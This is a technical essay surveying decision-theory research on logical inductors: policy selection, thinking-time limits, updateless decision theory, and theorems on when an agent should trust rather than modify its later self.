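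One program on the list is LIDT, which compares the expected utilities of the actions at day-n prices and returns the best action. An early state that expects no harm from later knowledge can choose this program and get the full benefit of the extra thinking. In the bet on a digit of π, the day-20 prices only need to imply that betting by the later prices does better than passing, even if they contain no information about the digit. In Newcomb's problem, the same early state could choose the program that takes only the opaque box regardless of the later prices.

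The early market has to price claims about a much later day n. Demski therefore assumes a stronger inductor, whose traders can run for exponential instead of polynomial time, and a notation that writes n in about log n symbols. The early prices can still be vague about day n, but Demski expects this to do little harm because the program reads the actual day-n prices before it acts.

If the early state can choose any program, it could choose one that ignores the day-n prices and runs some other reasoning method from scratch. Policy selection would then amount to letting the early agent write its own replacement. Demski replies that the useful programs in the cases he considers are short and fast, and rely on the day-n prices for most of the reasoning.

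The agent also has to explore by occasionally trying a program that doesn't look best. The day-f(n) market can't predict these trials, but anyone who can compute a little further can. This helps in cases like the seller who gives a discount to buyers known to take their time. An agent that tries a program that always takes its time would get the discount, and so learn what that program is worth.

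### What Demski claims for it

Demski's claims are about what the agent converges to as n grows, and most of them depend on f growing slowly enough:

- **5 and 10.** The agent ends up outputting 10, because exploration corrects any false estimate.
- **Counterlogical mugging.** The agent pays as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by day f(n), since paying is worth 45 on average before anyone knows the digit.
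- **Agent Simulates Predictor.** The agent one-boxes, provided it picks its program early enough for the predictor to follow the choice.

The last result depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever its price for one-boxing is at least 0.95, the best program one-boxes slightly more than 95% of the time and takes both boxes otherwise, which earns nearly $50 more on average than always one-boxing. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its price, each percentage point of two-boxing gains $10 and loses $10,000, so the agent always one-boxes.

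Demski's flower problem tests how early the choice has to be. A creator gives an agent an arbitrary utility function, but runs it only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If its early state doesn't yet know whether the agent exists, it chooses to plant. If the agent knows from the start, through its axioms or its senses, that it exists, policy selection no longer solves the problem so easily, because even the agent's earliest choice comes too late.

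In XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and costs 1,000, and the letter asks for 10. An agent that never pays loses 10 on average, all of it from the disaster. An agent that always pays loses the same 10, plus 9.90 on average because it receives the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster. The early state therefore chooses not to pay. An agent that uses conditional prices after reading the letter might pay, because paying is evidence that there was no disaster.

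Demski is less sure about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A plausible program cooperates with a probability slightly above the price of "the other player cooperates". If both players use it, each raises the other's probability until both nearly always cooperate. This isn't an equilibrium, since either player could gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other. Demski expects the outcome to change a great deal if the players choose their programs on different early days, and doesn't know what it would be.

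He is fairly sure that policy selection fails on Troll Bridge, because any f that keeps growing eventually reaches a day when the market's prices reflect the proof against crossing.

### When should the early state choose?

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because it depends on choosing f well, so that the early day comes after the prices have become sensible but before the agent learns whatever it would do better to ignore. He gives no principle for finding such a day and doubts that there is one, though he would be surprised if nothing formal could be said about the choice.

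This is another stopping problem, since the agent has to decide when to stop thinking about which program to use. But the computing time hardly matters, because the agent has to run the inductor through day f(n) anyway to reach day n. The drawback of choosing later is that the agent knows more when it chooses.

In a made-up example, the designer must pick one early day for two problems, the bet on a remote digit of π and a counterlogical mugging about a different digit. The market's prices reflect the terms of the mugging by day 10. It takes until day 20 for them to reflect that betting by later prices wins, and before then the program chosen using them passes on the bet.

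| The market learns the mugging digit on | Program chosen on day | Bet is worth | Mugging is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 10 to 19 | 0 | 45 |
| Day 30 | 20 to 29 | 1 | 45 |
| Day 30 | 30 or later | 1 | 0 |
| Day 15 | 10 to 14 | 0 | 45 |
| Day 15 | 15 to 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 15 | 20 or later | 1 | 0 |

With the harder digit, any day from 20 to 29 is best for both problems, but with the easier digit, no day is. Demski says you can always handle easier digits by choosing a slower-growing f. The agent then takes longer to converge to reasonable programs and must take stranger possibilities seriously. He regards this as a tradeoff in the problem rather than a defect of the method.

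The stopping rule could in principle choose the early day too, though this is an inference and Demski doesn't propose it. Each day, the agent would compare the value of the best program now with the expected value of choosing a program tomorrow. If it expects to learn the mugging digit tomorrow, choosing now is worth 45 and choosing tomorrow is worth 0, so it chooses now. The rule works as long as the market's prices reflect the structure of the problem before they reflect the digit. A commenter on Demski's post similarly suggested that the agent look for such problems from the beginning and decide as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognize these problems or to decide how to handle them.

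Another commenter suggested using an even earlier state to make the choice. The prices on day f(f(n)) would determine how to use the day-f(n) prices, which would determine how to choose an action from the day-n prices. If f is the base-2 logarithm, an agent that thinks until day 65,536 would choose its program on day 16, using a method it chose on day 4. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, only four traders have joined the market by day 4.

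Someone who had worked on a version with several such levels replied that the extra levels can help in particular cases. Each one gives more protection against learning something harmful, but it also gives more power to a very early state that makes sillier decisions. They argued that the problem can't have a general solution, because having sensible prices and knowing too much both depend on how much the agent has learned. To get the balance exactly right, the agent would need to know in advance which facts it should learn from, and it could know this only by luck or by thinking long enough to learn all of them. They concluded that people should study the kinds of problems that actually come up, along with human intuitions about them, instead of looking for a rule that provably works in every case.

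This reply seems right about a rule for every possible problem, but it doesn't rule out one that does well on most of them. A designer who knows roughly which problems the agent will face could test such a rule. One participant in the same discussion warned that an AI that ignores too much of what it learns could hand control to entities we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could miss large gains from cooperation.

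*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes ongoing attempts to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it observes.

### Thinking time in proportion to the question

Policy selection makes the whole decision using the prices from one fixed early day. Alternatively, the later agent could ask its earlier self specific questions. The earlier self can't have thought about every situation in advance, so it needs some time to consider each question when it arrives. But with enough time, it will work out exactly the facts it was supposed not to know.

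Diffractor, who showed that constant prices fail the logical induction criterion, suggested limiting the time to a fixed multiple of the question's length. The earlier self needs about that long just to read the question, so it is hard to see how anyone could demand less. Diffractor's examples are counterlogical muggings, where Omega says the digit came out even and asks for 10:

- **The third digit of π.** The digit is 4, which almost anyone can recall in the time it takes to hear the question. The agent keeps its money.
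- **The trillionth digit.** Its position takes only about a dozen digits to write. At one second per digit, the agent gets about 12 seconds, which is nowhere near enough to compute it. The agent pays.
- **The billionth digit, with its position written as a string of a billion ones.** Omega needs months to read this out, and the agent can compute the digit in the meantime. The agent keeps its money.

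The same goes for whether 206,892,346 is even. The agent can tell from the last digit, so it shouldn't treat the answer as unknown. This addresses the worry that an updateless agent would have to keep paying when the answer was as obvious as 2+2=4.

The rule also helps an agent deal with a much simpler one. Suppose the simple agent will cooperate only if it can follow the powerful agent's reasoning for not betraying it. If the powerful agent simulates the simple agent in full, it may find that the simple agent will defect, and defect too. If it instead asks its earlier self and uses the quick answer, both can cooperate.

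In Diffractor's human version of the rule, if you take a day to understand a situation, it seems reasonable to think about it for a week, while ten seconds would be unfair and a hundred years would raise suspicion. The rule makes the allowance depend sensibly on the question, but it doesn't settle how to choose f, because both the multiple and the earlier self are still choices. A multiple of seven feels about right for a person, but the argument gives no reason to prefer seven to a thousand, and an earlier self from day 4 would give poor answers at any multiple.

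### Why an inductor can't answer questions on request

An ordinary logical inductor can't follow this rule, because its beliefs on a given day are a finite list of prices, and it has no meaningful price for a sentence that isn't on the list. On day n, it might have reasonable prices for the first few thousand digits of some sequence and for digits at easily described positions, such as powers of 10. Its prices for other digits may be unreliable.

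The list also can't simply grow when a question arrives. Traders can base an order for one sentence on the price of any other, so the algorithm has to find all the day's prices together. And it has to keep every trader within budget, which means adding up what the trader would spend on the infinitely many questions that anyone might ask.

Diffractor's repair sorts sentences by length, placing them in an imaginary hotel with infinitely many floors, where a sentence with 30 symbols is on floor 30. On floor 30 on day 5, traders can use only prices from floors 1 to 30 on days 1 to 5. To find a price there, the algorithm has to solve at most 150 problems, one for each floor and day, each involving finitely many sentences.

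Each trader takes its money up the hotel. On each floor it places its bets, leaves some money to collect the next day, and carries the rest upstairs. Its budget on a floor is whatever it brought up plus whatever it left there the day before, so the algorithm can check that budget without knowing what the trader would do on all the floors above. When a bet pays out, the trader receives the money on the ground floor the next day.

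Diffractor generalizes this to other ways of sorting sentences into finite batches, provided that each batch depends on only finitely many others. The earlier market can then compute, on request, the price it would have given to a sentence of any length. But the limit on computation time applies only to the traders, so if the market searches for prices as the original algorithm does, the search could take vastly longer than reading the question.

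Diffractor describes three further problems, and none of them has a full solution.

The restriction that makes the hotel work also blocks some useful trades. A trader can no longer respond to a high price on a long sentence by buying a shorter one. The rule that today's expectation should match the expected future expectation relies on such trades, because claims about future prices are often longer than claims about present ones. The argument for waiting uses that rule in its last step. Putting all the short sentences on one floor restores the rule for them, but there is always some length beyond which it can fail. So an inductor built to answer questions for its later self might lose some of the reasons for trusting that later self, though this is an inference and Diffractor does not discuss waiting.

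Traders can also push prices to extremes without spending much. Prices could then imply that the agent's action in some remote situation matters enormously, and traders who were wrong would lose only fractions of a cent. Such errors can lock in bad decisions. In an auction like the one Oesterheld and colleagues use, a bidder must put down real money to claim that an action matters this much, which limits how many such claims it can make. Diffractor thinks an auction could be fitted into the hotel but hasn't worked out how.

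The last problem is that a trader that keeps moving money to higher floors might never get it back, and no program can always tell whether it will. Even if it does, it may wait so long that it trades on very few days. Diffractor is fairly confident that, for any fixed multiple c, prices on day n can eventually be good for sentences of up to cn symbols, and perhaps for sentences up to any fixed polynomial in n. Prices of much longer sentences will be useless. An agent in the very distant future should therefore consult a more recent version of itself, which again raises the question of how early a version to consult.

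### When would the agent leave its later self alone?

An agent that postpones a choice relies on its later self to choose well. It could instead change that later self in advance, for example by fixing tomorrow's bet today. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of a research project on this problem, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

Demski and colleagues studied this question in *Understanding Trust* for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent evaluates every action by its starting probabilities, whatever it has observed since. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a response to one observation at a time, while in UDT 1.1 it chooses its responses to all possible observations at once.

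UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks you to press a red or green button, erases your memory of the choice, tells you that this is the second time, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and anything else earns nothing. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion will press red on this one too. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares complete plans and presses green twice.

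In the model, some actions modify the agent itself, forcing particular responses to other observations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to.

UDT 1.1 has the simplest theorem. If a plan's utility depends only on the behavior it produces, so that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for modifying itself, then a plan that includes self-modification is never strictly better than the plan that produces the same behavior without it. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes one enormous choice at the start and has no later self to trust. They want results that follow the Vingean principle, under which an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail.

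They first prove a similar theorem for UDT 1.0 by assuming that the agent never gets stuck in a bad pattern like pressing red. But this nearly assumes the conclusion, because the agent trusts itself only because it assumes its choices are good.

In the main theorem for UDT 1.0, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. If the agent can act now to force a particular later action, doing so is provably no better than letting its later self choose.

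1. Forcing the response is worth the same as taking the harmless twin action, given that the later self would respond that way anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best available pair of an ordinary action now and a response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that pair if the later response is whatever a joint comparison of all such pairs would select.
4. The agent is certain that the later self, choosing its response on its own, will select the same one.
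5. The agent knows that its later self follows UDT 1.0, so this is what it already expects to happen. Some ordinary action is therefore at least as good as the modification.

Each step except the second uses an assumption. Another assumption lets a modification change only a single response, which can't itself be a further self-modification. Demski and colleagues hope to relax this restriction, but they expect some limit to remain for an agent that learns, because it can never observe all the results of a permanent change to itself.

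They name two weaknesses in the proof. It relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself, and the assumption in step 3 is rather strong. The agent doesn't need to know which response the comparison will select, but it must know or overestimate how good that response will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

The argument for waiting is a limited substitute. When payoffs are independent and the list of actions is fixed, an inductor's prices eventually imply that choosing on a later day is no worse than fixing an action today, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The agent doesn't need to assume that its later choice is good, because traders would profit if today's prices kept implying that choosing later was worse. Applying the argument here is an inference, and it covers only the case in which nobody responds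 to the agent's reasoning.

### Giving an inductor a starting point

Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of their theorems for ordinary probabilities that never change. An inductor's early prices are too poor to use as a fixed starting point.

One of their examples shows how an updateless agent might cope with bad starting beliefs. Omega plays the mugging game with a biased coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one.

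If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the estimate is 0.75, so the agent should pay. After 20 heads in 20, it is about 0.95, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay, as if the coin were fair.

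An updateless agent can learn from evidence whenever the predictor's reasoning takes that evidence into account. If thinking worked the same way, an agent could ignore its poor early prices in ordinary problems and use them only in problems where a predictor uses them too. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to achieve this for an inductor. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for inductors, but they say it isn't very good and led to no theorem about self-trust.

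Part of the difficulty is saying what the agent observes when it thinks. They suggest treating the inductor's whole list of prices as the observation. But a sentence that writes out tomorrow's list is longer than any sentence the market prices today. Eisenstat's unpublished construction, called Bayesian logical induction, keeps the market's prices for short sentences, apart from rounding, and adds prices for these very long ones. They must satisfy two conditions:

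- If today's prices are conditioned on tomorrow's list being Q, every sentence gets the price that Q gives it.
- Today's price for a sentence is the average of its prices on the possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is today.

This supplies what Good's theorem was missing, which was a set of possible results of thinking with a probability for each. For a bet like the one on π, Good's proof would then apply directly, and waiting a day would never look worse than acting now, with no error term to worry about. (Demski and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which again requires independent payoffs.)

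But the conditions allow a trivial solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's and so gives probability zero to any change in price. An agent that used these long-sentence prices to value waiting would never expect to learn anything by thinking, so it would always calculate a gain of exactly zero. Its prices for short sentences would probably conflict with this, since an inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues see this as a sign that the construction is incomplete.

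### Later work on trust

*Understanding Trust* appeared in the first issue of the proceedings of ILIAD, an AI alignment conference. The organizers wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that the quality was good overall, but they had assigned reviews to submitters at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

Demski's 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions, whose effects were certain, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. In notes on writing the paper, abramdemski (2025) credits Garrabrant's enthusiasm for the idea that instances of an updateless agent could communicate with each other. The notes also describe an incorrect first informal proof and an experiment in using Anthropic's Claude 4 to fill in the details.

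An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the assumption that the agent knows how good its later choice will be with a bound on how far the agent misjudges it. It finds that the error does not grow in the final comparison, so if the agent misjudges by at most 0.03, a self-modification can look at most 0.03 better than leaving the later self alone. The manuscript then argues that the average error over many rounds tends to zero for an agent that combines the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues with Eisenstat's construction.

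This would be a useful step, but nobody seems to have reviewed the argument. It needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or an agent that commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often. An agent that acts only once can't make that commitment. Because the result concerns averages, the agent could still wrongly want to rewrite itself on a particular day.

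*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation, not inductors, to examine whether an agent can check that a proposed change to its program is an improvement. It finds a gap that better evaluation methods alone can't close. The remedy is to limit how long the evaluation runs and to consider only a finite set of proposed changes. An agent that only chooses between acting now and waiting until one of a few fixed days already satisfies the second restriction.

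*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open what happens when the successor runs its own inductor. The results about self-trust work because the same market sets today's prices and tomorrow's, so a trader can profit by betting on the difference. An agent that waits still uses the same market, but one that hands its decision to a newly built machine would need some other reason to trust that machine's prices. The manuscript suggests that the communication mechanism in Demski's sequel might help provide one.
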